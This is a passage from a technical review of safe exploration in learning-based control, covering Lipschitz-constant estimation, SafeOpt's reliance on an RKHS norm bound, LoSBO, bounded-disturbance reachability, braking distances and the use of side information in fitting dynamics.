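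The idea is that the maxima cluster below an upper limit, and the shape of their distribution shows roughly where that limit is. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) explains the theorem behind the choice of curve. If the distribution of such maxima converges as the batches grow, it must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* adds a standard statistical check that the maxima fit the curve, though passing it means only that the data don't clearly contradict the curve.

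Neither the largest slope in the data nor the fitted curve reveals a feature that the samples missed. Suppose a safety value stays close to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, with small ripples whose slope is at most 2, except for a V-shaped dip to −1 that is 0.02 wide. The sides of the dip have a slope of about 200. A hundred random samples all miss the dip about 13 per cent of the time, and regularly spaced samples 0.05 apart can miss it every time. When the samples miss it, the largest slope in the data is at most 2, and the fitted curve describes the ripples well. Drawing more batches from the same data doesn't help. With L = 2, the controller would certify the dip as safe.

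*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a guarantee for such estimates. With about 300 independent sample pairs, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of new pairs drawn in the same way will have a slope above the estimate. The paper concludes that, with enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant, but this doesn't follow from the guarantee alone, because a dip that affects fewer than 1 per cent of pairs can be arbitrarily steep. A learning controller also doesn't draw its states in the same way, since it is designed to move towards the edge of the region its data covers.

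### What a finite-sample guarantee requires

Ruling out the dip requires a limit K on how fast the slope can change. Suppose there is one input and no noise, and the measurements are a distance h apart. The average slope between two neighbouring measurements equals the true slope somewhere between them, so the slope anywhere in that gap differs from the average by at most Kh. If K = 100, h = 0.01 and the steepest average is 2, the true constant is at most 3. This limit on K excludes the dip because even a rounded version of it would need a K of about 80,000.

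The number of measurements rises steeply with the number of inputs. Huang considers functions on a box with sides of length M and proves that, even without noise, no method can guarantee an error below ε with fewer than

(MK / 20ε)ᵈ

measurements, where d is the number of inputs and distance has its ordinary meaning. With M = 1, K = 100 and ε = 1, this is 5 measurements for one input, 625 for four and nearly 10 million for ten. Huang also gives an estimator whose needs grow at the same rate, so the exponential growth is unavoidable but no worse than this. Gaussian noise makes the problem harder. For four inputs, halving the error takes about 16 times as many measurements without noise and at least 256 times as many with it. This work also appeared in a journal, as Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*.

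*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that n random samples give a poor estimate by 3 exp(−nκδ²ᵈ⁻¹), where δ is the tolerance and κ depends on d. With four inputs (d = 4), halving the tolerance multiplies the required number of samples by 128.

So an engineer who wants to learn L from data first needs the same kind of prior knowledge about K. For the pendulum's gravity term, physics bounds both K and L by g/l, so there is no need to estimate L. The measurements also have to cover the whole region where the controller will rely on L, including places that may turn out to be unsafe. A rover can't use slopes it recorded on level ground to bound the steepness of the next crater wall. Data from similar machines or places can help if there is reason to believe they are similar enough.

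### Contact, friction, switching and saturation

Many machines have behaviour that changes abruptly, and no finite L may exist.

Smoothness fails most clearly when objects make contact. Suppose two identical carts are rolling towards a wall at 1 metre per second, one a millimetre ahead of the other. The leading cart hits the wall just before the end of a time step and rebounds at half a metre per second, while the other has not quite reached it. Their next velocities differ by 1.5 metres per second, so the slope of next velocity against position is 1,500 per second. This slope has no upper limit, because the carts can be arbitrarily close together and still have only one hit the wall within the step.

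Engineers can restore a finite constant by treating the wall as a very stiff spring. With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre and a 4 kg cart, L is 25,000 per second squared, about a thousand times the pendulum's value. A measurement then certifies a region about a thousandth as wide. This matters little if the safety constraint is to avoid the wall, because a safe controller keeps the cart from touching it and needs smoothness only up to that point. A walking robot cannot avoid the problem this way, because it has to make contact with the ground at every step.

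Dry friction pushes against the direction of motion with a roughly constant force. With 2 newtons of friction, the 4 kg cart decelerates at 0.5 m/s² in either direction, so its acceleration jumps by 1 m/s² as its velocity passes through zero. Here a one-sided bound can replace the Lipschitz constant. It requires only that

(f(a) − f(b)) · (a − b) ≤ ρ |a − b|²

for all a and b, where f is now the rate of change of the state. This limits how fast two neighbouring motions can move apart but lets them come together abruptly. Under the same action, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of e^(ρt) in time t. Dry friction satisfies the condition with ρ = 0, because it slows both carts until they stop. The cart's next velocity, one time step later, is therefore a smooth enough function of its present velocity, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, even though its acceleration has no such constant.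 *Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Parameterization Using Interval-Based Global Optimization* includes one-sided Lipschitz functions among the standard classes for observer design.

The one-sided bound does not help with the extra force often needed to start an object moving. Suppose the cart needs 3 newtons to start but only 2 to keep going. With a push of 2.9 newtons it stays still, and with 3.1 it accelerates at about 0.28 m/s². The acceleration jumps as the push increases, and this jump makes the two cases diverge.

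A system that switches between different conditions needs a piecewise model, with a separate constant for each condition. For example, a cart may brake well on carpet and badly on ice. Measurements on the carpet then provide no information about braking on the ice, and the controller needs the location of the edge between them. Near a possible edge, it has to allow for both surfaces. If the edge could be anywhere and the change could be any size, the model gives no guarantees beyond the points already measured.

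A limit on the size of the jump, such as the constant c in Xie and Guo's looser slope condition, can fill this gap. In the robot example, c = 0.5 reduces the certified distance from 0.45 to (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, and if c is 0.9 or more, the engineer can't certify any new positions. The engineer has to justify c as well as L.

Actuator saturation does not invalidate a Lipschitz constant. A motor that delivers at most 8 newtons follows its command up to that force and then stays there, so its response never becomes steeper than it would be without the limit. But the response has a corner at 8 newtons, where no finite K exists, so the finite-sample guarantees above no longer apply. Sensor saturation is more dangerous. If the reading stays at its maximum while the true value keeps rising, the error exceeds the assumed noise bound and the estimated slope is too low.

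### What recent safe exploration still assumes

Yang and colleagues write that almost all safe exploration methods assume some kind of continuity. The starting requirements changed little between the 2019 paper and the two from 2026.

| Work | What is unknown | Slope limit | Known at the start | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues (2019) | The dynamics | Separate constants for states and actions, estimated beforehand | A safe set with known routes between its states | None |
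| Yang and colleagues (2026) | The dynamics | A constant no smaller than the true one | A list of possible outcomes that always includes the true one and leaves some region certifiably safe | None |
| Murali and colleagues (2026) | The safety and reward values | One known constant for both | A safe set and the dynamics | Random, with a known limit on its spread |

The main advance of Murali and colleagues is a method that takes far less computation than the Gaussian-process methods they compare it with. The agent estimates the safety value at a state by averaging measurements taken within a distance λ of it. The error allowance must then include Lλ, because the true values at states that far apart may differ by that much. More data reduce the part of the allowance that is due to noise, but not the Lλ part.

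They tested the method on simulated grids with random safety values, using L = 0.08, and then kept the same number for a map of real terrain on Mars. There the safety value is minus the tangent of the ground's slope, and the limit is 29 degrees. They therefore assume that this tangent changes by at most 0.08 per unit of distance on the map, but they don't use the terrain to justify that figure. The agent entered no unsafe cells, which is encouraging, but an agent can also avoid them by luck when L is too low. The reported count of 1,979 certified safe states is puzzling, because the 40 by 40 map has only 1,600 cells.

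Murali and colleagues, citing Huang and colleagues, suggest that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the RKHS norm that Gaussian-process methods usually need. This is reasonable on a two-dimensional map, because without noise the number of measurements needed grows only with the square of the accuracy. A rover's operators could calculate L from orbital elevation data before landing, if the images are sharp enough to show the steepest changes in the ground.

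## Gaussian processes and a bound that is hard to justify

Many methods for safe exploration use a Gaussian process instead of the simple slope limit from the last section. A Gaussian process can average out noise, and it gives an error band that narrows as data arrive. The width of the band depends on both the data and a number that the engineer has to supply, and that number is harder to justify than a Lipschitz constant.

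### From measurements to a band

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. Given a list y of measurements and an assumed noise variance λ, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ at any input x are

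μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured inputs, K contains those between the measured inputs themselves, and I is the identity matrix. Far from all data the prediction returns to zero, or to a simulator's output if the engineer has one. The band runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and a safe controller acts only where the lower edge meets the constraint.

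Suppose the robot from the last section measures a safety value of exactly 1 at position 0, and ℓ = 1. At position 0.4 the prediction is 0.92 and σ is 0.38. The controller certifies this position with β = 2, because the lower edge is 0.15, but not with β = 10, which puts the lower edge at −2.9. With the same data, the certified stretch ends at 0.47 for β = 2 and at 0.10 for β = 10.

### SafeOpt and its extension to dynamics

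In 2015 Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine or a medical treatment without trying unsafe settings on the way. Each setting x has an unknown performance f(x), and it is safe if f(x) is at least h. The algorithm starts from a few settings known to be safe. In each round, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, it does the following:

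- It updates the Gaussian process and computes the lower edge of the band.
- It certifies new settings by the slope rule from the last section, with the lower edge of the band as the lower bound.
- Among the certified settings, it picks out those that could be the best and those that could help to certify new ones.
- It tries whichever of these has the widest band.

Researchers have since used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers and to adjust deep brain stimulation. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm to several constraints at once. Its proof relies on the true functions lying inside the bands.

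In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause applied the idea to dynamics. Their method uses a rough model of the system, a Gaussian process that learns the model's remaining error, and a Lyapunov function, which is a kind of energy that is lowest at the resting point. A state passes if this energy falls at the next step under all the dynamics in the band. If every state below some energy level passes, a path that starts below that level stays there. The agent takes measurements only where all the dynamics in the band keep it inside this region. As the band narrows, the region can grow. The method needs Lipschitz constants and an initial controller that works near the resting point. Berkenkamp and his colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum.

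Both guarantees hold with high probability, provided that the band contains the true function everywhere and at every step.

### The kernel, its function space and the norm

For the proof that the band does contain the true function, the engineer has to get three separate things right.

The first is the kernel, including its length scale. Each kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

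f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

and the others are limits of such sums. The unknown function has to belong to this family, which is the second requirement. The third concerns its RKHS norm, which for a sum of bumps is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The engineer has to supply a number B that is at least as large as ‖f‖.

The same function can have very different norms under different kernels. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists exact norms for some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1, using three kernels from the Matérn family that differ in how smooth their functions are. The norm of sin(2πx) is 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the middle one and 64.7 under the smoothest. The norm of |x| is 1.53 under the roughest kernel but infinite under the other two, because |x| has a corner and so does not belong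 to their function spaces. The response of a motor that saturates has the same kind of corner.

One defence of the membership assumption is that many kernels are "universal", meaning that functions from their family can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Fiedler and colleagues accept this as a mild qualitative assumption but point out that belonging to the family is a much stricter condition. For example, smooth functions can approximate |x| ever more closely, but under a smooth kernel their norms grow without limit as they do, so no finite B bounds them all.

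### How the norm enters β

With exact measurements, the link between the norm and the band is simple. Every function in the family satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · σ(x),

so a band with β = B is certain to contain f. For noisy measurements, Fiedler and colleagues use a bound that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, published in 2012:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

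Here R limits the spread of the noise and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The second term allows for noise and can be computed from the data once R is known. The first term is the norm bound, B. A larger data set makes σ smaller but does not reduce B.

In the robot example, a function with norm 10 can pass through the measurement of 1 at position 0 and be as low as −2.9 at position 0.4. A controller that used β = 2 would certify position 0.4 as safe.

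Under the squared exponential kernel, a norm bound of B also limits a function's slope to at most B/ℓ. With B = 10 and ℓ = 1, the limit is 10, and a controller that used only the Lipschitz constant L = 10 would certify 0.10 units around the first measurement, the same distance as the Gaussian process with β = 10. The Gaussian process can do better as measurements accumulate, because the norm also restricts how fast the slope changes. An engineer who can justify B has therefore already justified a Lipschitz constant. The reverse does not hold in general, because a function with a modest slope may have a sharp corner and therefore an infinite norm.

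### The criticism of SafeOpt in practice

Fiedler and colleagues' first complaint is that, as far as they know, no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants had used a valid β. The bounds in the original proofs were often so wide that the algorithm could not explore. Programmers therefore set β to a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the theoretical guarantee.

The value 2 comes from assuming that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The band with β = 2 would then contain the value of f at any one input with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a machine has one fixed f, which may be an untypical draw or not a plausible draw at all. The proof also requires the band to hold at all inputs and in all rounds at once.

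Their second complaint is that a valid β needs B, and that nobody knows how to get B from ordinary engineering knowledge. The norm can be expressed in many ways that help with intuition. For some kernels it is a weighted sum over the frequencies in f, with heavy penalties on high frequencies, like a generalised energy. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no non-trivial case in which someone has turned realistic knowledge of a system into a value for B. Choosing a very large B to be careful doesn't help either, because an engineer with no sense of the norm's scale can't tell what counts as very large.

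This may be slightly too pessimistic for the simplest case. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on the interval from −1 to 1, the norm has an explicit formula:

‖f‖² = ½ ∫ (f′(x)² + f(x)²) dx + ½ (f(−1)² + f(1)²)

If the slope of f is at most L and its size at most M, the norm is at most √(L² + 2M²). For sin(2πx) this gives a usable bound of 6.4, compared with a true norm of 4.5. But the bound depends mainly on L, which is a Lipschitz constant, and other cases require more. The next smoother Matérn kernel also requires a limit on the second derivative. With two or more inputs, a slope limit is not enough even for the rough kernel. The squared exponential kernel requires control over derivatives of every order, which few engineers could provide.

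### Experiments with a known norm

To test whether the shortcut matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with known norms. In the first experiment, they drew 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each. The band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in 27 per cent of cases on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the band nearly always held for some functions and nearly always failed for others. The measurements covered only inputs from 0 to 1, while the check ran from −2 to 2, so part of the failure rate reflects the band's behaviour far from any data.

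A band can fail somewhere without the algorithm acting on the error, so the second experiment ran SafeOpt itself. It again used 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each. The Lipschitz constant was 10 per cent above the true value, and the safety threshold was slightly below each function's average value, so every task had safe and unsafe regions. When β came from the formula, the accepted probability of failure was 1 per cent.

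| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (slope limit and noise bound) | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

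Final performance is the margin above the threshold at the best setting found, as a share of the largest possible margin.

The paper's text reports 2,862 unsafe runs in 10,000 for β = 2 and 1,338 for B = 2.5, as results for a single function. The table shows that these are the rates for the worst function in the set, and that the averages are far lower. The worst function is the relevant one because the theorem bounds the rate of unsafe runs at 1 per cent for every function that meets its assumptions. An average of 0.859 per cent should not reassure an engineer whose machine resembles the function that failed 13 per cent of the time.

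An incorrect kernel can also cause violations. In another test, with Matérn kernels, the algorithm received the true norm but a length scale four times too long. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe behaviour in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, but both are far above 1 per cent.

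These artificial functions don't show how often a real quadrotor has violated its constraints under β = 2. Reported hardware experiments have often gone well, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β can be a useful rule of thumb. They conclude that SafeOpt, as people run it in practice, is a cautious optimiser and doesn't guarantee hard constraints. An engineer could also tune β on the machine until violations stop, but the tuning would involve violations, and SafeOpt is meant for systems where violations are unacceptable.

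### Using the formula, or avoiding the norm

The most direct repair is to compute β from the formula. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-β-SafeOpt, and the middle three rows of the table show its results. With B set to the true norm, it had no violations but failed to get started in nearly a third of the runs. Computing β this way restores the proof, but the engineer still has to know B. When B was set to a quarter of the true norm, violations occurred again.

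Their other algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies new settings by the robot's rule from the last section, using only the measurements, the slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the noise. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad kernel or β can waste time but can't make the algorithm unsafe. Engineers can therefore tune β freely, even during operation. If L and E are correct, every setting LoSBO tries is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees safety only with high probability.

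In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit. A setting just above the threshold is safe, but noise can push its reading below the threshold and lead an operator to press the emergency stop. The larger E prevents these false alarms.

LoSBO removes the norm bound and relies instead on the Lipschitz constant L, which SafeOpt already used. It adds a requirement that the noise have a hard limit, whereas the formula for β also permits Gaussian noise, which has no such limit. LoSBO also certifies from one reading at a time, so it can't reduce the allowance E by averaging repeated measurements. In the experiments, its Lipschitz constant was computed from the function that was supposed to be unknown. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest getting the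 constant from physics or detailed simulations and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether it is reasonable. This is a fair position because, although a wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong B, an engineer is much more likely to notice that a slope is implausible.

SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually explore everything it safely can does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some unusual functions, although this did not happen in any of their tests. Both algorithms search over a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant without a grid keeps the same safety rule, and Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten dimensions.

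### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody can derive B, it may be possible to estimate it from the data. When measurements are exact, the Gaussian process prediction has the smallest norm of all functions in the family that pass through the data, and this norm can be computed. The true function also passes through the data, so its norm is at least as large. More points raise this lower bound, but choosing B from it requires knowing where it will stop rising.

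Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues proposed fitting a curve to the rising norms, assuming that they approach their limit exponentially. Wenzel and colleagues, including Tokmak, describe this as a heuristic and instead use a power law, which is supported by a theorem. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the norm of the part that the prediction still misses shrinks like a power of the largest gap between measurements, a faster convergence that approximation theorists call superconvergence. One version of the method fits such a power law to the rising norms and reads off the limit. The other fits the differences between successive predictions and sums them to get an estimated upper bound.

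For f(x) = x² between −1 and 1 with the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the squared norms of the predictions from 3, 5 and 9 evenly spaced points are 2.313, 2.475 and 2.518. The second increase is about 27 per cent of the first. If each later increase is the same fraction of the one before it, the squared norm approaches 2.535, which gives a norm of 1.592, compared with the true norm of 1.5916.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the method on nine functions with one or two inputs, using up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Where they could calculate the true norm, the upper-bound version came within about half a per cent of it. One entry in their table is slightly below the true norm (4.49873 against 4.49880), although they write that this version always gave an upper bound, so the result is an estimate. They call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the theorem describes what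 happens as the gaps between points shrink to zero, and any real data set is finite.

The safety value with the narrow dip from the last section shows what can go wrong. Its norm under the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) is about 20, and nearly all of that comes from the dip. If the measurements miss the dip, the norms of the predictions settle below 2, and the fitted curve looks excellent.

A more basic problem for a learning controller is that the method needs exact measurements on a dense grid over the whole region, including the parts that may be unsafe. Wenzel and colleagues state this requirement, and their application meets it. They used a fast formula to approximate a control law for a chemical reactor that requires solving a slow optimisation at every step. Evaluating the slow law on a computer is safe and gives exact values. They estimated a norm of 45.96, built an approximation from 50 random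 points, and found no violation of the resulting error bound at 10,000 grid points. When the unknown function is the behaviour of a physical machine, the engineer has to assume in advance that sampling everywhere is safe, which B was supposed to help establish.

### Accepting a fixed share of unsafe trials

The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) allows some violations, but guarantees that at most a chosen share α of the trials will be unsafe, whatever the constraint function. With α = 0.1, for example, up to two of 20 trials may be unsafe.

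The algorithm works like SafeOpt, except that it adjusts β after each trial. A running score rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one, and β increases with the score. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the band covers everything, so the algorithm may use only the settings known to be safe at the start until the score falls again. The guarantee follows from counting violations and having those safe settings to return to, so it would hold even if the Gaussian process's predictions were useless.

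In simulations, SafeOpt had no violations when its kernel was right and its B was at least the true norm. When either condition failed, its share of unsafe trials rose above 10 per cent, the new algorithm's target, while the new algorithm stayed below it. With everything specified correctly, SafeOpt's solutions reached about 83 per cent of the optimum and the new algorithm's about 84.5 per cent. In another test, the algorithms recommended films, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. The true norm was unknown, so Zhang and colleagues followed earlier work and gave SafeOpt B = 3.

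This approach removes the norm bound, the kernel assumption and the Lipschitz constant from the guarantee. In return, the user must be able to tolerate some violations, and α can't be zero. The algorithm must also be able to detect each violation and continue after it. If the feedback is noisy, the algorithm adds a margin when it classifies low readings as unsafe, which requires either a limit on how often large errors occur or a sample of the noise. These conditions are reasonable for film recommendations and for a robot that falls over harmlessly, but the guarantee is not useful for a cart that must never hit the wall, because it would still allow collisions in up to a tenth of the trials.

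### What a known norm bound makes possible

In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) assume the norm bound and use it to prove their results. Their agent learns unknown non-linear dynamics in one continuous run, without resets, and must keep its states and actions within fixed limits throughout.

They assume that each component of the dynamics belongs to the function space of a known kernel and that its norm is at most a known bound B. They also assume that the noise is bounded and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. The agent starts in a known safe set and has a controller that keeps it there under all dynamics in the band. It can also steer between any two states in that set within a fixed time.

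The functions inside the bands then form an uncertainty class. The agent's plan must be safe for every function in the class and must end in the safe set. For at least one function in the class, it must also lead to a state where the band is still wide.

The true system may not follow that particular function, so the agent may never reach the state it was aiming for. It learns something anyway. If the model is accurate to within ε and the noise is at most η, the planned and actual paths differ after h steps by at most

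(ε + η)(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01, η = 0.001, L = 1.5 and ten steps, this bound is about 1.25. If the actual path strays further than that, it must have passed through some state where the model was not accurate to 0.01, and the measurement there is informative. If the path stays within the bound, the agent gets close enough to its target to find a wide band there too.

Prajapat and colleagues use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never breaks a constraint and finishes exploring in a finite time that they can bound. By then it can certify, up to a small tolerance, all the truly safe behaviour it could reach by gradual changes from what it already knew to be safe. The noise sets a lower limit on the tolerance. A second algorithm explores only as far as a task requires, and ends with a nearly optimal plan if the agent also knows the dynamics inside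 the safe set accurately. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, the gap between its performance and that of an agent that knew the dynamics was about a tenth of the gap for two simpler methods.

Prajapat and colleagues note that the reasoning works for any model with a valid error band, given a condition that ensures exploration ends. With a Gaussian process, the band's validity depends on B, which enters their β as it does SafeOpt's. If an engineer sets B to 2.5 when the true norm is 10, the theorem no longer applies, yet the results look better because the band is narrower, the certified region is larger and the calculated exploration time is shorter.

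## Assuming bounded dynamics and bounded disturbances

Most engineers could say how hard a drone's motors push and how strong a wind it should be able to fly in, but few could give the RKHS norm of its dynamics. Limits on thrust and wind speed are stated in newtons and metres per second, so a colleague can check or dispute them.

### Three bounds and a worst-case prediction

Safety arguments use three different bounds of this kind:

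- A rate bound limits how far the state can move in one step, whatever causes the movement: |xₖ₊₁ − xₖ| ≤ r.
- A disturbance bound limits the outside influence in each step: |wₖ| ≤ W.
- A model error bound limits the gap between the engineer's model f̂ and the true dynamics: |f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)| ≤ ε for all states and actions in some region.

Each of them gives a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given later time. A plan is safe if all the reachable sets along the way satisfy the constraints.

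If we know only that the state moves at most r per step, then after n steps it lies within nr of where it started. This calculation needs no model of the dynamics, but the resulting set of possible states grows equally in every direction, whatever the controller does. The bound is mainly useful for working out how long the system can go unmonitored. For example, a cart that can never exceed 3 metres per second needs at least a third of a second to reach a wall one metre away.

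With a model, the state after n steps lies within

(ε + W)(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

of the model's prediction, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. This is the sum that Prajapat and colleagues used, and it grows quickly when L is above 1. Tube-based predictive control therefore adds a feedback rule that keeps pulling the state back towards the plan. If that rule brings the effective L down to 0.5, the error never exceeds 2(ε + W), however long the run.

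The numbers ε and W enter this formula in the same way, but data affect them differently. If the engineer has the cart's mass wrong, the same push at the same speed always produces the same error, so measurements can reduce ε, but they can't make the next gust weaker. Model error also tends to depend on the action. If the cart weighs 10 per cent less than the assumed 4 kg, the predicted acceleration is wrong by about 0.2 m/s² at the full 8 newtons and not at all when the motor is off. An engineer who adds this error to W has to allow for it even while the cart is coasting.

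Suppose the cart coasts at 1 metre per second. If the engineer knows only that its acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s² in either direction, the cart may travel anywhere from 0 to 2 metres in the next second. If she knows that the track is level and that draughts and friction amount to at most 0.4 newtons, the cart travels between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. Over ten seconds, the same force can shift it by up to 5 metres either way.

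### A braking distance

A car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle. It travels 10 metres during the half second its controller takes to react, then another v²/2a while braking, where v is its initial speed and a is its deceleration. The total stopping distance is 43 metres if the engineer assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², but 60 metres if the engineer assumes 4 m/s².

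A gap of 50 metres is therefore safe under one assumption and unsafe under the other, although the car and the road are the same. If the controller assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² and waits until the gap is 43 metres, but the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 metres per second, more than half its original speed.

Both totals leave out the time that brakes take to build up force. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a driver model that follows UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, in which the car's deceleration reaches at most 6 m/s² and rises by no more than 12.65 m/s² per second. At 20 metres per second, this build-up raises the 43-metre total to 48 metres. Driver models also differ in their maximum deceleration. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving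 systems* (2024) compares one that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds with another in which the driver first lifts a foot off the accelerator and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s².

### Where the numbers come from

Actuators are the easiest source of bounds. The cart's limit of 2 m/s², for example, follows from its mass and the maximum force listed on the motor's data sheet. Energy conservation can also give a bound, even when the engineer knows little about the motion. A load that swings from rest and drops by half a metre can't move faster than √(2 × 9.8 × 0.5), or about 3.1 m/s, whatever path it takes. Friction only slows the load, but the bound fails if somebody pushes it.

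Materials limit forces too. An ordinary car whose tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.8 can't brake at more than 0.8 × 9.8 = 7.8 m/s² on a level road. A racing car can brake harder because its wings press it onto the road. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) gives the example of one that brakes at 4 g, about 39 m/s², and argues that a controller that always allowed for such a car ahead would be far too cautious.

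Physical limits of this kind are maxima. They bound how hard the car in front could brake, but the controller also needs a guaranteed minimum for its own car's braking. Ice, worn pads or a heavy load can reduce that braking far below the data sheet value, so the minimum has to come from measurements or from a restriction on where the car may drive.

Pedestrians have no data sheet, so engineers use the largest measured value plus a margin. A literature review summarised by IEEE (2022) shows how much this value depends on the sample. In one laboratory study the fastest walker reached 1.8 metres per second and the fastest jogger 4.0. For people crossing a road illegally, one source gives a maximum of 4.6 and another entry gives 12.4, which is about as fast as anyone has ever run. An engineer who had read only the laboratory study and added a generous 50 per cent to the jogger's speed would have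 assumed a maximum of 6.0, less than half the highest figure.

Even a large sample from the right population leaves room for new records. If past and future observations come from the same source, in no special order, the chance that the highest of n + m observations is among the m future ones is m/(n + m). After 1,000 observations, the next one has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of setting a record, but the next 9,000 have a 90 per cent chance of including one. Hence the margin, whose size the data don't determine. (Checking a bound against new data while the system runs is a separate task.)

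### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so an engineer who wants a value for W has to cut the tail off somewhere. For a controller that takes ten steps a second, with independent disturbances of standard deviation σ:

| Assumed limit W | Average time until a disturbance exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 37 seconds |
| 5σ | 2 days |
| 6σ | 1.6 years |

The last row depends on the Gaussian curve being accurate six standard deviations out, where hardly anyone has data. If it is, a limit of 6σ seems good enough for most machines and needs only twice the margin of 3σ. But if one step in a million brings a gust from a different source, the true waiting time is about 28 hours, and σ would barely change.

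A hard bound W on the disturbance can be too conservative to be useful. Wind force is finite, so some true bound exists, but a W large enough to cover every storm would keep a drone on the ground. Operators usually pick a lower W and don't fly when the forecast exceeds it. Whether the bound holds then depends partly on operators following that rule.

### Facts that are not numbers

An engineer may also know something about the form of the dynamics. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2020), in *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information*, show why this can matter more than extra measurements. Their system moves around a circle at constant speed:

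ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁

Suppose the engineer records one full turn at radius 1, with perfect measurements at every instant. Adding (x₁² + x₂² − 1)·g(x) to the dynamics, for any function g, still changes nothing on the circle. If g(x) = x, a state that starts at radius 1.01 goes to infinity in about two time units, less than a third of the time of one turn. This is the same problem as with f₁ and f₂, except that the engineer now has infinitely many data points.

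Ahmadi and El Khadir call any knowledge apart from the recorded motion "side information", and describe six types that a fitting algorithm can use:

- the value of the dynamics at certain points, such as an equilibrium where the system stays put;
- a symmetry;
- the sign of some variable's rate of change in a region;
- whether that rate rises or falls as another variable grows;
- an invariant region, which the system never leaves once inside;
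- an energy that stays constant or never increases.

A known fact narrows down the remaining candidate systems only if it is true of some and false of others. For example, the fact that the disc of radius 2 is invariant rules out the exploding system, which pushes outwards at that radius, but the fact that the centre is an equilibrium doesn't, because it is also an equilibrium of the exploding system.

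An epidemic gives a case where an equilibrium does help. Let x be the infected share of a population. Health officials find that it grows by 0.03 a week when x = 0.1 and by 0.05 a week when x = 0.2, and they want to fit a quadratic curve. Infinitely many pass through both points:

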